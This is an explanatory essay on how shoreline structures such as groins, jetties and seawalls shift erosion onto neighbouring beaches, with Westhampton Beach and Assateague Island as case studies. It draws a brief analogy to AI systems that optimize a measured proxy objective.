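# Harm pushed outside the measured area, in coastal engineering and in AI

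## Sand movement, shoreline structures and measured objectives

Groins and jetties are walls that run out from a beach into the water. A groin traps sand on the beach beside it, and a jetty keeps a harbor mouth or inlet open for ships. Both interrupt the flow of sand that waves carry along a coast, which can leave the next beach short of sand. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. A system can improve on the measurements used to train or score it while harming people or things that nobody measured. The coastal problem is older, and it is easier to check because surveyors can measure the sand on both sides of a wall.

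### How sand travels along a coast

Waves usually reach a beach at an angle. As they break, they stir up sand and drive a slow current that carries it along the shore. Engineers call this movement longshore drift. It can reverse from one day to the next as the waves change direction, so the long-term effect depends on the net drift, which is the sand that moved one way minus the sand that moved back. The updrift side of a structure is the side sand arrives from, and the downdrift side is the side it would move on to.

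Near Kill Devil Hills and Nags Head, on North Carolina's Outer Banks, the net drift of sand runs from 100,000 to 260,000 cubic yards a year, or 27 to 71 dump trucks a day. Those figures come from *Effects of Hard Structures on Sandy, Open-Ocean Coastlines* (2026), a review by the N.C. Coastal Resources Commission Science Panel, whose volunteer scientists advise the state's coastal regulator. On the south shore of Long Island, New York, the drift may reach 600,000 cubic yards a year at Fire Island Inlet, according to Tanski's *Long Island's Dynamic South Shore*, a primer for general readers. All such figures are rough, and the Coastal Wiki article on the subject calls field measurement of drift "notoriously difficult".

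A littoral cell is a stretch of coast within which sand circulates, with little entering or leaving at its ends. Inlets, capes and submarine canyons often mark the ends because sand that reaches these places, called sinks, tends to settle and stop circulating.

Sand also moves toward and away from the land. A storm drags it off the beach into an underwater bar, and gentler waves bring much of it back over the following weeks. Tanski reports that this can move the waterline on some Long Island beaches back and forth by as much as 270 feet in a year. A beach that looks narrow in March may therefore not have lost any sand permanently.

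### What the structures do

A groin works as a partial dam. A high, tight groin stops nearly all the sand that reaches it until the beach has grown out to its tip, while a low, porous or notched one lets some sand continue over or through. A terminal groin stands at the end of an island, beside an inlet, and holds sand that would otherwise wash into the channel. Breakwaters lie offshore, parallel to the beach. They calm the water behind them, so sand settles there and the drift weakens, as it does at a groin.

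Jetties are typically five to ten times as long as groins and reach much deeper water, so they can trap more sand, although that is not their purpose. Tidal currents through an inlet also build shoals out of sand that would have continued along the coast, and these shoals may hold more sand than the beach that piles up against a jetty. Tanski estimates that the seaward shoal at Shinnecock Inlet, on Long Island, contains about 8 million cubic yards.

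Seawalls and revetments, which are sloped rather than upright, protect the land behind the beach but not the beach itself. An eroding beach would normally shift landward, but a wall blocks it, so the beach narrows until it disappears. The wall also traps dune sand that would have fed beaches downdrift, and once the shore on either side has retreated, the wall juts out and acts as a groin. Galveston, Texas, built its seawall after a hurricane killed more than 6,000 people in 1900. The N.C. Coastal Resources Commission Science Panel reports that the wall has since protected the city through several hurricanes. However, most of the wall has little or no beach in front of it, and the unprotected shore just past its western end retreated by more than 10 feet a year between 1963 and 2005.

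Nourishment and sand bypassing are remedies that move sand instead of blocking it. Nourishment brings sand from elsewhere to an eroding beach. Bypassing uses machines to carry sand past a structure that blocks it. At Fire Island Inlet, dredgers remove more than 800,000 cubic yards every two years and put most of it on the beaches downdrift. Neither remedy changes the waves, so somebody has to keep paying to move more sand.

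Engineers have written much of this into their own rules. *EM 1110-2-1100 (Part V)*, a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers design manual, discourages "trapping littoral drift" as a stated purpose for groins because the phrase implies taking sand out of the system. The Corps also tells designers to always include beach fill with a groin, so that the structure starts out full and sand can pass it sooner. Filling helps, but even a filled row of groins will hold back some sand and cause some erosion downdrift.

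### The sediment budget

A sediment budget is an account of the sand that enters, leaves and stays in a stretch of coast over a period. Its one equation is

change in volume = sand in − sand out.

Suppose 300,000 cubic meters of sand arrive at a beach each year and 300,000 leave it, so the beach is stable. Then somebody builds a structure just updrift that traps 60,000 cubic meters a year. Only 240,000 now reach the beach, but the waves are as strong as before and still carry 300,000 away. The beach loses 60,000 cubic meters a year, the same amount the structure traps.

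Turning that volume into a distance takes two more numbers. One is the length of shore that shares the loss, say 5 kilometers. The other is the height of the active profile, the slope of sand from the top of the dry beach down to the depth where waves stop moving much of it. When a shoreline retreats, this whole slope retreats with it. For a height of 8 meters,

60,000 ÷ (5,000 × 8) = 1.5 meters of retreat a year.

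The height is realistic. Tanski gives a rule of thumb that a cubic yard of sand makes about one square foot of dry beach, which works out to an active height of 8.2 meters.

The length is the least certain figure. If the same loss were concentrated on one kilometer, the shore would retreat 7.5 meters a year, which any homeowner would see. Spread over 20 kilometers, the loss would cause less than 40 centimeters of retreat a year. Even 1.5 meters a year is hard to detect on a beach whose waterline can move 270 feet (82 meters) within a year, because steady retreat at that rate would take more than fifty years to cover the same distance. The loss of 60,000 cubic meters may also be smaller than the error in the drift estimate.

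### Shoreline change beside a barrier

The budget leaves open how the loss spreads along the shore. The engineer Pelnard-Considère published an equation in 1956 that answers this for a simple coast, and Larson, Hanson and Kraus (1987), in *Analytical Solutions of the One-Line Model of Shoreline Change*, set out its derivation along with more than 25 solutions. Let x be distance along the coast, y the distance the shoreline stands seaward of its original position, t time, and D the height of the active profile. The drift Q depends on the angle α between the breaking wave crests and the shoreline:

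Q = Q₀ sin 2α,

where Q₀ grows with the size of the waves. If the waves come in at an angle α₀ to the general line of the coast, and the shoreline at some point has swung round by a slope ∂y/∂x, then for small angles

Q ≈ 2Q₀(α₀ − ∂y/∂x).

Conservation of sand supplies the other half. Where more sand leaves a short piece of coast than enters it, the shoreline there must retreat: D ∂y/∂t = −∂Q/∂x. Putting the two together gives the Pelnard-Considère equation,

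∂y/∂t = ε ∂²y/∂x², with ε = 2Q₀/D.

The same equation describes heat spreading along a metal bar. Bigger waves raise ε and speed up the change. A taller active profile slows it down because more sand has to move for each meter of shoreline.

Now put a wall across a straight beach and let no sand pass. The drift at the wall must be zero, so the shoreline there has to lie parallel to the wave crests. Under that condition the shoreline right beside the wall moves by

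2 tan α₀ √(εt/π),

seaward on the updrift side and landward by the same distance on the downdrift side. Take the coast from the budget example, with a drift of 300,000 cubic meters a year and an 8-meter profile, and let the waves arrive at about 6 degrees (0.1 radians). This time the wall blocks everything. After one year the beach has grown by about 69 meters on one side and shrunk by about 69 on the other. After four years both figures have doubled, to 138. The disturbance also travels. At the end of the first year the change 1.2 kilometers from the wall is about 9 percent of the change beside it, and by the fourth year that same fraction has reached 2.4 kilometers.

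Sand begins to pass when the updrift beach reaches the tip of the wall. For a wall of length L this happens at

t = πL² / (4ε tan² α₀),

or about two years for a 100-meter groin on this coast and a little over eight years for a 200-meter one. Erosion downdrift then eases, though slowly. By the approximate formula that Larson and colleagues give for this stage, about half of the drift gets past the 100-meter groin after four years and about four-fifths after 21. If one feeds that reduced supply into the equation on the downdrift side, the retreat next to the groin levels off near 100 meters while the eroded stretch goes on lengthening. A happier case exists too. Where the passing sand climbs quickly to the full rate of the drift, the hollow beyond the groin fills and the shoreline straightens again.

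The equation assumes that a moving beach profile keeps its shape, that no sand travels alongshore below a fixed depth, that the waves never change, that angles are small and that sand is always available. Larson and colleagues compared the solution with a fuller numerical one and found that it loses accuracy at wave angles of around 30 degrees. The solution also omits the bending of waves into the sheltered water behind a long jetty, which changes the pattern of erosion there. They recommended numerical models for design work, and engineers still use such models to estimate erosion downdrift of structures, as in *LONGMOR modelling and applications* (2025).

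The symmetry of gain and loss follows from conservation of sand and the assumption that the same waves act on both sides, so it is not separate evidence that a given groin did harm. Pelnard-Considère tested the theory in a laboratory, as the Corps notes in *EM 1110-2-1100 (Part III)* (2002), but the comparison that Larson and colleagues reproduce covers only the updrift beach. Evidence for the downdrift side has to come from real coasts.

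### What the North Carolina panel found

North Carolina's Coastal Resources Commission asked its Science Panel to review the evidence after a run of losses on the Outer Banks, where the sea has destroyed 32 houses since 2020, all in Buxton and Rodanthe. The panel delivered the final version of its review in August 2026. Its central finding is that every structure that reduces erosion by trapping sand increases erosion downdrift, whether it is a rock groin or something less visible under water. Groins concentrate the damage close by, where it is easy to photograph, while breakwaters and porous groins spread it along more of the coast. The longer a structure stands on an eroding shore, the farther its effects extend. The added erosion often leads neighbors to ask for a groin too.

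One of the panel's examples is Presque Isle, a sandy spit in Lake Erie where a federal project authorized in 1986 placed 58 breakwaters. By 2006 the shore at the downdrift end had retreated about 500 feet, and over the next two decades it retreated roughly 500 more. This suggests that the breakwaters contributed to the erosion, but the panel gives no rate of retreat from before they were built, so it is hard to say how much of the loss they caused. The earlier rate would serve as a baseline, the state of affairs against which one judges a later change to be harm.

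The N.C. Coastal Resources Commission Science Panel also describes places where a structure has done little visible damage. At Fort Fisher, a Civil War earthwork, the Corps finished a granite revetment in 1995. It had predicted that the beach in front would vanish and that the shore to the south, which was already losing more than 10 feet a year, would lose another 1.6 feet a year. The state accepted this because more than five miles of undeveloped public land lay downdrift. Two years later a nourishment project put sand on the beaches to the north, the drift carried it past the fort, and the southern shore grew for at least a decade. At Fort Macon, the beach beside a terminal groin from the 1960s is stable. The groin is low and porous, and dredgers have placed 10 to 12 million cubic yards of sand nearby since the late 1970s. The added sand accounts for much of the result in both places,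 and the panel expects Fort Macon's beach to become less stable if the supply stops.

Bald Head Island is a partial exception. Its terminal groin, finished in 2015, catches sand that was on its way into a shipping channel. Sand that settles in a channel does not naturally reach another beach, so in principle a structure can trap it without depriving a neighbor, and the Corps lists stretches where sand is "lost without return" among the places that suit groins. But the Corps also dredges the channel and, in each six-year cycle, puts the sand on Bald Head Island twice and on neighboring Oak Island once, so some of the sand the groin holds might otherwise have reached Oak Island by barge or pipe.

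Stable shores with plenty of sand are another exception. Tanski cites three decades of studies on Long Island in which revetments on such shores were buried under the beach most of the time, stopped storm waves when exposed, and were then covered by sand again.

So the panel's claim that downdrift losses always equal updrift gains holds for sand that would have reached a neighbor, but needs adjusting where the sand was leaving the system anyway. The panel advises North Carolina to be slow to allow more structures, and to require that any it does allow have a funded plan for monitoring the neighboring shore, with thresholds that trigger repair or removal. The panel also asks for an account of who gains and who loses, citing the economists Dundas and Lewis, who estimated that in Oregon shoreline protection was worth 13 to 22 percent of the value of the land behind it, while unprotected land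 next door lost 8 percent of its value.

### Displacement, new harm and unnoticed harm

An optimizer is a person, institution or program that selects actions by how they score on an objective. A town that picks the groin design with the most beach per dollar is an optimizer, and so is a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts an AI model and keeps the changes that raise the model's score.

A proxy objective is the measurable goal an optimizer is given in place of everything its designers care about. The town cares about homes, tourism and probably its relations with the next town, but the contract specifies beach width. The measured region is the set of places, people or quantities that count in the score. On a coast it may be a physical area, such as one mile of sand. For an AI system it could be the user's satisfaction or the number of automated tests a program passes. AI researchers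 have formal models of what an optimizer does to the things its objective omits.

Displacement is a gain inside the measured region made possible by a loss outside it. A gain and a loss that merely happen in the same year do not qualify. In the budget example, the project beach gains 60,000 cubic meters of sand because that sand does not reach the neighboring beach.

Newly created harm has no matching gain. The Corps warns that a groin that is too long, or that lets no sand through, can jet sand seaward, where it may help nobody. Suppose the neighbor still loses 60,000 cubic meters, but 10,000 of those are carried offshore and the project beach gains only 50,000. Then 50,000 is displacement and 10,000 is new harm. The distinction matters because a better design could prevent the loss of the 10,000 without any loss to the project, whereas giving back the 50,000 means giving up the wider beach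 or buying sand from somewhere else.

A loss can lie outside a project's goals and still be well known. The Corps foresaw the extra erosion at Fort Fisher and published an estimate of it. At Buxton, the Navy built three groins around 1970 to protect a base, and the shoreline to the south shows a visible landward step. The N.C. Coastal Resources Commission Science Panel notes that nobody has analyzed the downdrift side as closely as the groins. Repeated nourishment makes such losses harder to see because fresh sand covers the underlying rate of erosion. Whether people notice a loss affects who complains and when, but not how much sand is lost.

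The comparison between coasts and AI has limits. Sand obeys conservation of mass, so a surveyor who finds extra sand on one beach has good reason to look for a shortage on another. No such law covers AI. A model can get better at a task without making anything else worse, so each AI case needs evidence of both the loss and how it reached somebody. The same volume of lost sand can also do different amounts of harm, since a foot of shoreline retreat does far less harm along an empty state park than in front of a row of houses.

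Coastal engineers also differ from programs that pursue a score because they have to deal with budgets, employers and local politics. Tanski writes that some dredging crews on Long Island dumped sand offshore, where it was lost to the beaches, because that was cheaper than carrying it downdrift. In northern New Jersey, modeling in 1989 indicated that new sand would last longer if the state removed the longest groins. Removal cost too much, and fishermen and environmental advocates wanted to keep the rocks as habitat, so engineers cut notches in 28 groins instead.

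People in these jobs can argue about who should bear a loss before it happens. When the North Carolina panel presented its draft in June 2026, the commissioner Lauren Salter, who had lost her own home to a hurricane, said that placing a structure is "picking who gets protected at the expense of someone else", according to WFAE's *'You're picking who gets protected'*. Another commissioner, Jordan Hennessy, objected that no nourishment project has to meet the requirements the panel proposed. In August the commission voted 6 to 4, with three abstentions, against a motion to support repealing the state's ban on most such structures. Coastal Review's *CRC seawall science skeptics attempt 'political stand'* (2026) reports the vote. Coastal Review's publisher, the North Carolina Coastal Federation, favors keeping the ban.

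## Westhampton Beach, where groins protected one stretch and stripped the next

Westhampton Beach is on a barrier island between the Atlantic and a shallow bay, about 90 miles east of New York City. The island runs 24.6 kilometers from Shinnecock Inlet in the east to Moriches Inlet in the west, and the net drift carries sand westward along it. Between 1965 and 1970 the Army Corps of Engineers built 15 groins in the island's western half. The beach among them grew wide and high, but the beach just west of them eroded, and in December 1992 the ocean broke through it into the bay.

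### A plan built in reverse

The island was eroding before the groins were built. *Westhampton Beach*, Tanski's record of a 1988 workshop where seven outside experts reviewed the site, puts the long-term retreat at about 1.5 feet a year. After a 1938 hurricane opened Shinnecock Inlet, the retreat reached 6.8 feet a year in places. Storms also occasionally cut through the island, including at one spot near the village in 1938, 1958 and 1962.

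In the 1950s the Corps planned to widen the beach with sand, watch whether the sand stayed, and add groins only if it did not. The plan allowed for up to 23 groins, built eastward from Moriches Inlet, against the drift. That order limits the damage if work stops early, because each new groin goes in updrift of a stretch that already has groins and sand. A crew that starts at the updrift end always leaves an unprotected beach just downdrift of its latest groin.

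Congress authorized the project in 1960 as part of a plan for 83 miles of coast. The 1962 storm breached the island at Westhampton. As the Corps recounts in *EM 1110-2-1100 (Part V)*, Suffolk County and other local interests persuaded it to build the groins in the reverse order, from east to west, starting where waves washing over the island had first threatened buildings.

The first 11 groins went up in 1965 and 1966 without sand fill between them. *Functioning of Groins at Westhampton Beach, Long Island, New York* (Nersesian, Kraus and Carson, 1992) attributes the missing fill to local economic problems. In 1968 a storm removed more than 735,000 cubic yards of sand from 6,000 feet of beach west of the groins. The Corps responded to the erosion by building four more groins in 1969 and 1970, this time adding about 1.9 million cubic yards of sand dredged from the bay.

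A third stage would have added six groins and their fill along the next 2.9 kilometers, but it never began. The East Hampton Star's *Engineers consider massive armoring plan* attributes this to the county executive, John V.N. Klein, and others who wanted the shoreline to shift naturally. *A Case Study in the Effects of Coastal Engineering Structures* instead cites a shortage of money. Both could be true, since the county was paying part of the cost. The last groin, number 15, was 5 kilometers short of Moriches Inlet.

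### What the surveys found

The Corps got the wide beach and high dune it wanted on the most vulnerable part of the island. To measure the change, Nersesian and colleagues assembled ten beach-profile surveys made between 1962 and 1991, seven sets of shoreline positions from aerial photographs, and one mapping survey. The profile surveys typically followed at least three lines in each compartment (the space between two groins), from the foot of the dune to a depth of 8 meters. The researchers used the 1962 survey as the baseline for the first 11 groins and a 1966 survey for the other four.

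| Stretch of shore | Period | Shoreline change per year |
|---|---|---|
| First 11 groins | 1962–89 | 2.6 to 3.7 m seaward |
| Last 4 groins | 1966–89 | about 2.3 m seaward |
| West of groin 15 | 1962–75 | at most 1.9 m landward |
| 370 m west of groin 15 | 1975–89 | about 6.5 m landward |
| Farther west | 1975–89 | about 5.0 m landward |

By 1991 the beach between the groins averaged about 70 meters wide, and wind had piled some of the trapped sand into new dunes. Storms had done significant damage in only one of the 14 compartments, in 1980.

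Retreat west of the groins reportedly tripled after the second stage of building, but the earlier period used for comparison, 1962 to 1975, includes nine or ten years when groins were already standing. It therefore does not show what the beach would have done without them. The dredged sand may also have held the earlier rate down. According to Tanski, the sand in the western compartments by 1988 was too coarse to be the original fill. This suggests that most of the fill had washed out, and the drift would have carried some of it west. The retreat rates from before the groins, 0.5 to 2.1 meters a year, are a better baseline, and the later rate of 6.5 meters a year is still at least three times as fast.

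According to the surveys, the average compartment gained 129,000 cubic meters of sand between 1962 and 1991. The whole field gained 1.8 million, or about 62,000 a year. Nersesian and colleagues put the net drift at 300,000 cubic meters a year. On those figures, the groins kept about a fifth of the sand.

The true share was probably larger, because the 1.8 million cubic meters includes only sand above a reference level close to mean sea level and leaves out the underwater part of the active profile. Multiplying the surveyed advance by a full profile 8 meters high gives roughly 3.3 million cubic meters, or about 120,000 a year. The drift may also be less than 300,000 cubic meters a year. Terchunian and Merkert (1995), in *Little Pikes Inlet, Westhampton, New York*, put it at about 200,000 cubic yards, or 150,000 cubic meters. Depending on the figures used, the groins held back between a fifth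 and about three-quarters of the drift.

The experts at the 1988 workshop thought that the groins and the beach immediately to their east held even more sand, 5 to 7 million cubic yards. They cited a sediment budget in which this section of shore gained 5.7 million between 1967 and 1979. That gain is hard to believe because, even after subtracting the dredged fill, it comes to more than 300,000 cubic yards a year, and the workshop put the entire net drift at only 200,000 to 300,000.

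Nersesian and colleagues report that the stretch where the missing groins would have stood lost 315,200 cubic meters above the reference level between 1979 and 1991. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 1.8 million, because it covers fewer years and only part of the eroding shore. Nersesian and colleagues left the sediment budget of the whole island for other work, so the surveys show that one side gained and the other lost, but not that the amounts were equal.

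Some sand got past the groins, but it traveled along an underwater bar that rejoined the shore about a mile west of groin 15, too far away to help the nearest houses. Erosion was worst within that mile, and by 1988 waves were washing over the island there five or six times a year. Tanski adds that long, high groins like these tend to push sand seaward. The loss of any sand pushed too far out to return is new harm rather than displaced harm, and there is no estimate of how much was lost this way.

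### Whether politics or design was at fault

Nersesian and colleagues conclude that the erosion came from "administrative, economic, and political decisions and not engineering miscalculation". Nersesian was a senior engineer at the Corps's New York District, which built the groins, and his co-authors worked at a Corps research center. Homeowners were suing the Corps at the time. None of this makes the measurements suspect, and the paper documents the harm plainly, but the Corps had a strong interest in who was blamed.

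Much of their case is sound. The original plan was to place sand first and build groins later, if at all, starting from the other end. Fill would have eased the erosion, and North Carolina's rules for terminal groins now require it in advance. Six more groins would have covered the stretch with the worst damage. The workshop's experts, who had no local interests, also expected that extending the groin field and filling it with sand would hold the beach there.

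But finishing the project would still have left a stretch of shore downdrift of the last groin. The eastern end of Fire Island, across Moriches Inlet, was already about 100,000 cubic yards a year short of the sand it needed to stay stable. Tanski reports that a longer groin field could worsen this shortage unless somebody moved sand past the inlet. The experts thought the extra damage would be small, since the inlet's jetties probably diverted more sand than new groins would. They also thought shorter groins would let more sand through while keeping a narrower beach, which implies that the length of the existing groins was part of the problem.

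The beach beside the last groin was left exposed for political reasons, and the size of the groins helps explain how badly they starved it of sand. The Corps also agreed to the reversed order. The first lesson Nersesian and colleagues draw is that nobody should begin a groin project if there is doubt about finishing it without significant delay. Engineers could have applied that rule in 1965, when the county had no money for the sand.

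### The neighbors before 1992

People noticed the harm early, and the four groins of 1969 and 1970 were a response to it. Houses began to disappear in the storms of the late 1970s, according to *Geology of the New York City Region*. In 1980 the island broke open just east of Moriches Inlet, and closing the gap and armoring the bay shore cost about $11 million. Tanski attributes that breach to scour from the bay side, so the groins were probably not its main cause. The same year, a cooperative of 74 families asked a federal court to order action against the encroaching sea. In *Westhampton House, Inc. v. Carey*, Judge Bramwell (1980) called the case "a bureaucratic snarl engendered principally by the forces of nature".

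Most of the property value was on the protected side. A 1984 report put the assessed value of land and buildings at about $25 million west of the groins and $144 million behind and east of them. Removing the groins would have cost about $12 million and sent enough sand west to ease the erosion there for 15 to 20 years, but it was unattractive because the more valuable side would have started eroding again.

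State and federal agencies proposed a $124 million beach nourishment program instead. New York's secretary of state ruled in 1987 that it conflicted with the state's coastal policies, partly because it offered little public benefit and no public access to the beach. The experts who met the next year warned that doing nothing would lead to new inlets, probably near the groins.

### The breaches and the lawsuit

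The four-day storm of December 1992 opened two gaps in the island west of the groins, which Terchunian and Merkert traced from monthly aerial photographs. Pikes Inlet, about 4,500 feet from the last groin, was larger at first but shallow, and it closed within two months as sand drifted in and the Corps added more. Little Pikes Inlet, only 1,000 feet from the last groin, began about 100 feet wide. Measured along the main road, it widened by as much as 116 feet a day in late winter and reached 5,000 feet. Closing it that autumn took 1.5 million cubic yards of sand and 1,800 feet of steel sheeting.

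According to the paper, Pikes Inlet filled because it lay beyond the worst of the groins' effect, whereas little sand reached Little Pikes Inlet. The comparison is suggestive, but the inlets also differed in shape. Little Pikes had a straight channel 18 feet deep, which fast tidal currents kept scouring. The groins also can't be blamed entirely for the breach, because the island had broken open several times before they were built. But they had left this part of the island narrower and lower, and the inlet formed about where the 1988 experts had expected one.

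The East Hampton Star reports that more than 100 houses were lost. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Yorkers Sue Over Sandless Beaches* puts the number at more than 150 and says only 60 were still usable. The homeowners had been suing the federal, state and county governments since 1982, arguing that the groins and the inlet jetties had damaged their beach. They had little influence as a homeowners' association. In November 1993 they voted to form their own village, West Hampton Dunes, which gave them more money and standing to continue the case (Moran, 2013, *West Hampton Dunes Will Mark 20th Anniversary Of Incorporation*).

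The parties settled in December 1994. The governments guaranteed a beach able to withstand severe storms for 30 years, let the owners rebuild, and paid the village $2 million. In return, the public gained access to the beach. Settling also spared the owners a trial they might have lost because of government immunity, which was an obstacle in the later Montauk Harbor case.

Published figures for the settlement range from $2 million to $200 million because they count different things. The owners claimed $200 million in damages, which nobody paid. Moran gives $80 million for the whole restoration plan, including 30 years of upkeep. The best guide to the actual cost is the Corps's fact sheet, *Fire Island Inlet to Montauk Point, NY* (2021), which lists about $20 million for construction and another $19 million for sand up to early 2009. A further round in 2014 cost $14.2 million, according to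 Campbell (2014), in *Beach Nourishment Begins In Westhampton Beach*. Those payments total about $53 million, excluding some work due in 2011 that has no price in the fact sheet, so $80 million over 30 years is plausible.

The village later sued the state again over whether the settlement let residents build along the bay for 30 years without wetlands permits, according to Newsday's *West Hampton Dunes sues state over right to build on barrier island*.

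### Keeping the beach in place

In the repair, known as the Westhampton Interim Project, the Corps shortened the two westernmost groins, numbers 14 and 15, and built a new one between them so that the field tapered toward the open beach. It filled the compartments between the groins with sand to help sand move west, built a dune beyond the last groin, and committed to adding sand as needed until 2027. Orrin Pilkey, a Duke University geologist who had taken part in the 1988 workshop, predicted in 1996 that the restoration would fail.

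So far it has worked. *Beach Nourishment, Shoreline Change, and Dune Growth at Westhampton Beach, New York* (Bocamazo, Grosskopf and Buonuiato, 2011) reports that monitoring since 1996 found a stable shoreline and growing dunes west of the groins. When Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, the village lost little more than shingles. Bocamazo, who spent 27 years on the project as a Corps engineer, credits the dunes with preventing an estimated $107 million of damage, according to C+S (2022). The Corps was again judging its own work, but the houses are still standing. The mayor estimated that property in the village was worth $750 million by 2013.

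Repeated sand replacement keeps the shoreline in place. Bocamazo and colleagues found that the project area lost an average of 180,000 cubic yards a year, about 138,000 cubic meters. That is more than twice the yearly volume that Nersesian and colleagues measured between the groins, though much of the difference may be because the two surveys counted different things. In 2005 the Corps put back 759,000 cubic yards to cover four years of losses.

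The original rebuilding took 4.5 million cubic yards of sand from the seabed directly offshore and left a basin 20 feet deep. Wright (2024) reports in *Beach Nourishment Projects Will Get Underway December 1* that fishermen describe the basin as a dead zone and that dredgers now have to go farther for sand. He put the cost of the nourishment round planned for early 2025 at about $44 million.

That round was part of the interim project's successor, the Fire Island to Montauk Point project, which covers the same 83 miles Congress authorized in 1960. A 2016 draft plan proposed continuing the work at West Hampton Dunes and shortening two of the Westhampton groins, according to 27east's *Army Corps Will Rebuild Beaches In Hampton Bays, East Quogue*. In July 2026, New York State completed agreements with the Corps, the county and five towns for the next phase. *Pacts finalized for next phase of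 83-mile Fire Island to Montauk Point* (Chayes, 2026) reports that work should continue for 30 to 50 years, on a timetable that depends on when dredges are available.

A storm tested the arrangement within three months. Newsday's *East End towns clean up, assess nor'easter erosion damage* (2026) reports that the worst erosion on eastern Long Island in late September 2026 was just west of Shinnecock Inlet, on the same barrier island but updrift of the groins. At one beach the sea washed away almost everything up to the pavilion. In November the state asked the Corps for emergency repairs to this project and three others on the south shore, warning that another major storm could make them fail. The program that would pay for the repairs received $40 million this year (Lewis, 2026, *New York asks Army Corps of Engineers to make emergency repairs*), which is less than the estimated price of the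 2025 round at West Hampton Dunes alone.

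## Assateague Island and the return of sand blocked by jetties

At Westhampton, the Corps replaces lost sand with new sand from the seabed. At Ocean City Inlet, on Maryland's Atlantic coast, it digs up sand that a pair of jetties diverted and carries it to Assateague Island, where the drift would otherwise have taken it. The Corps has done this bypassing since 2004.

### A channel for boats

Until 1933 a single barrier ran along this coast. Ocean City was a growing resort, and the land to the south was mostly undeveloped. That August a hurricane broke through the barrier at the south end of the Ocean City boardwalk. Congress had already authorized an artificial inlet for commercial boats about 8 kilometers farther south, but it decided to keep the new opening instead. Work on the north jetty began in September, according to *Natural Sand Bypassing and Response of Ebb Shoal to Jetty Rehabilitation*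 (Buttolph, Grosskopf and colleagues, 2006). The south jetty was complete by May 1935, and by August dredgers had cut a channel 61 meters wide and 2.6 meters deep.

The project was meant to create a channel that boats could use, and the local fishing industry flourished, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Sediment in Motion at Ocean City*. Surveyors had mapped the seabed in 1929, before the inlet existed, so engineers could later compare the shoals around the inlet with the earlier seabed.

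### Where the sand went

The net drift of sand runs south, from Ocean City toward Assateague. Sand first piled up against the north jetty in a wedge of beach that engineers call a fillet. Within three years the fillet had reached the top of the jetty and sand was getting into the inlet, so the jetty's landward section had to be raised by 1937.

Erosion downdrift of a simple groin would start to ease once sand could pass, but the tides at this inlet kept removing sand. The outgoing tide built a crescent-shaped bank, called the ebb shoal, off the inlet's mouth, and the incoming tide built a flood shoal in the bays behind the islands.

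By the mid-1970s a bar had formed between the ebb shoal and Assateague, and some sand could cross to the island unaided. But waves bending around the shoal probably pushed some of that sand back north, where it leaked through the low south jetty into the channel. The Corps raised and sealed the landward part of that jetty in 1985, which helped stabilize the northernmost 1.5 kilometers of the island.

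The fillet widened Ocean City's beach, but the shoals added to no one's beach, and the ebb shoal obstructs boats. Sand from the shoals can go to Assateague without narrowing Ocean City's beach, so this harm is easier to repair than the damage at Westhampton.

### What happened to Assateague

The shorelines of Assateague Island and Ocean City no longer line up. *Ocean City inlet*, a captioned photograph from the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS), shows Assateague's shoreline 500 meters landward of Ocean City's in about 1980. By 2002, USGS put the offset at about 1 kilometer and reported that the jetties' effects extended about 15 kilometers south.

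Estimates of Assateague's own retreat vary more. Buttolph and colleagues cite a 1977 figure of 500 meters, and NASA gives nearly 700. *Assateague Island National Seashore North End Restoration Project Introduction*, a National Park Service account from about 2004, gives "more than 350 meters". The later Park Service figure is lower than the 1977 one, so these figures can't form a single time series. They probably come from different stretches of shore, since retreat is usually greatest near the inlet.

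As the shore retreated, the beach became lower and the island lost beach and dune habitat. The northern end is home to the piping plover, a threatened shorebird, and to seabeach amaranth, a rare beach plant. Geologists predicted that storms would open new inlets there. These would expose the mainland to more erosion and weaken the flow through the existing channels, which would then need more dredging.

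By 1956, people working on the jetties had good reason to know about the effects that NASA writes were "initially overlooked". The shore had retreated so far that the landward end of the south jetty needed about 845 tons of new stone. The repair protected the jetty but did not help the island. Erosion on Assateague was not destroying rows of houses, which may be one reason a restoration plan took another four decades.

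The hurricane, not the Corps, opened the inlet, and even without jetties the inlet would have trapped sand for as long as it stayed open. The restoration plan still uses the unbroken coast before 1933 as its baseline, which makes the Corps responsible for the effects of keeping the inlet open as well as for the sand piled against the jetties.

### Repaying the loss and restoring the flow

In the 1990s the Corps studied the problem with the Park Service, the state, the county and Ocean City, and their 1998 report included a sediment budget. Surveys of Assateague alone could have shown how much sand was missing, but not where it had gone. *Regional Sediment Management for Atlantic Coast of Maryland and Assateague Island Seashore* (Laczo, Gomez and Blama, 2013) reports that the budget indicated the jetties were diverting sand offshore and into the inlet, and that bypassing was needed to make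 up for it.

Sixty years of erosion had left the island low and narrow, and it was still receiving too little sand each year. The plan therefore combines a single large delivery of sand with a restored yearly supply. The large delivery alone would rebuild the beach, but the beach would then start eroding again, as happened at Oceanside, California. Restoring only the yearly supply would leave the island close to breaching.

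The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers made the one-time delivery in 2002, placing 1.8 million cubic yards of sand from Great Gull Bank, an offshore shoal. The yearly supply began in 2004 and was authorized for 25 years. The Corps' 2020 *Finding of No Significant Impact* and the accompanying environmental assessment give the target as 189,000 cubic yards a year. USGS put the cost of the whole plan at $63 million.

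The 2002 delivery replaced only part of the sand the jetties had blocked, according to the Park Service account. The 1.8 million cubic yards delivered equaled nine and a half years of supply at the target rate of 189,000 a year, and the jetties had stood for about 67 years. A shortfall at that rate for the whole period would total about 12.7 million cubic yards. The actual total is uncertain, partly because some sand began crossing naturally in the 1970s, but the delivery was probably a small fraction of it.

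### How the bypassing works

The Corps normally sends a small dredging ship each spring and fall. The ship sucks up sand from the shoals and channels, carries it to Assateague and releases it in water 3 to 4.5 meters deep, where waves spread it. The larger of the two ships, the Murden, typically carries 512 cubic yards, so meeting the yearly target would take about 370 trips. The dredges that supply Ocean City's beach carry around ten times as much per trip, but the water over the ebb shoal is too shallow for them.

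Dredging the wrong part of the shoal could interrupt the natural flow of sand to Assateague or take sand from another beach. Buttolph and colleagues used a computer model of waves, tides and sand movement to look for a safer place to dredge. They identified a tongue of sand on the shoal's north side, which the outgoing tide builds as it swings northward and slows. Dredgers could remove this sand without blocking the natural route south or depriving Ocean City, and the tide would bring more. The tongue was also encroaching on the navigation channel, so removing it would help boats.

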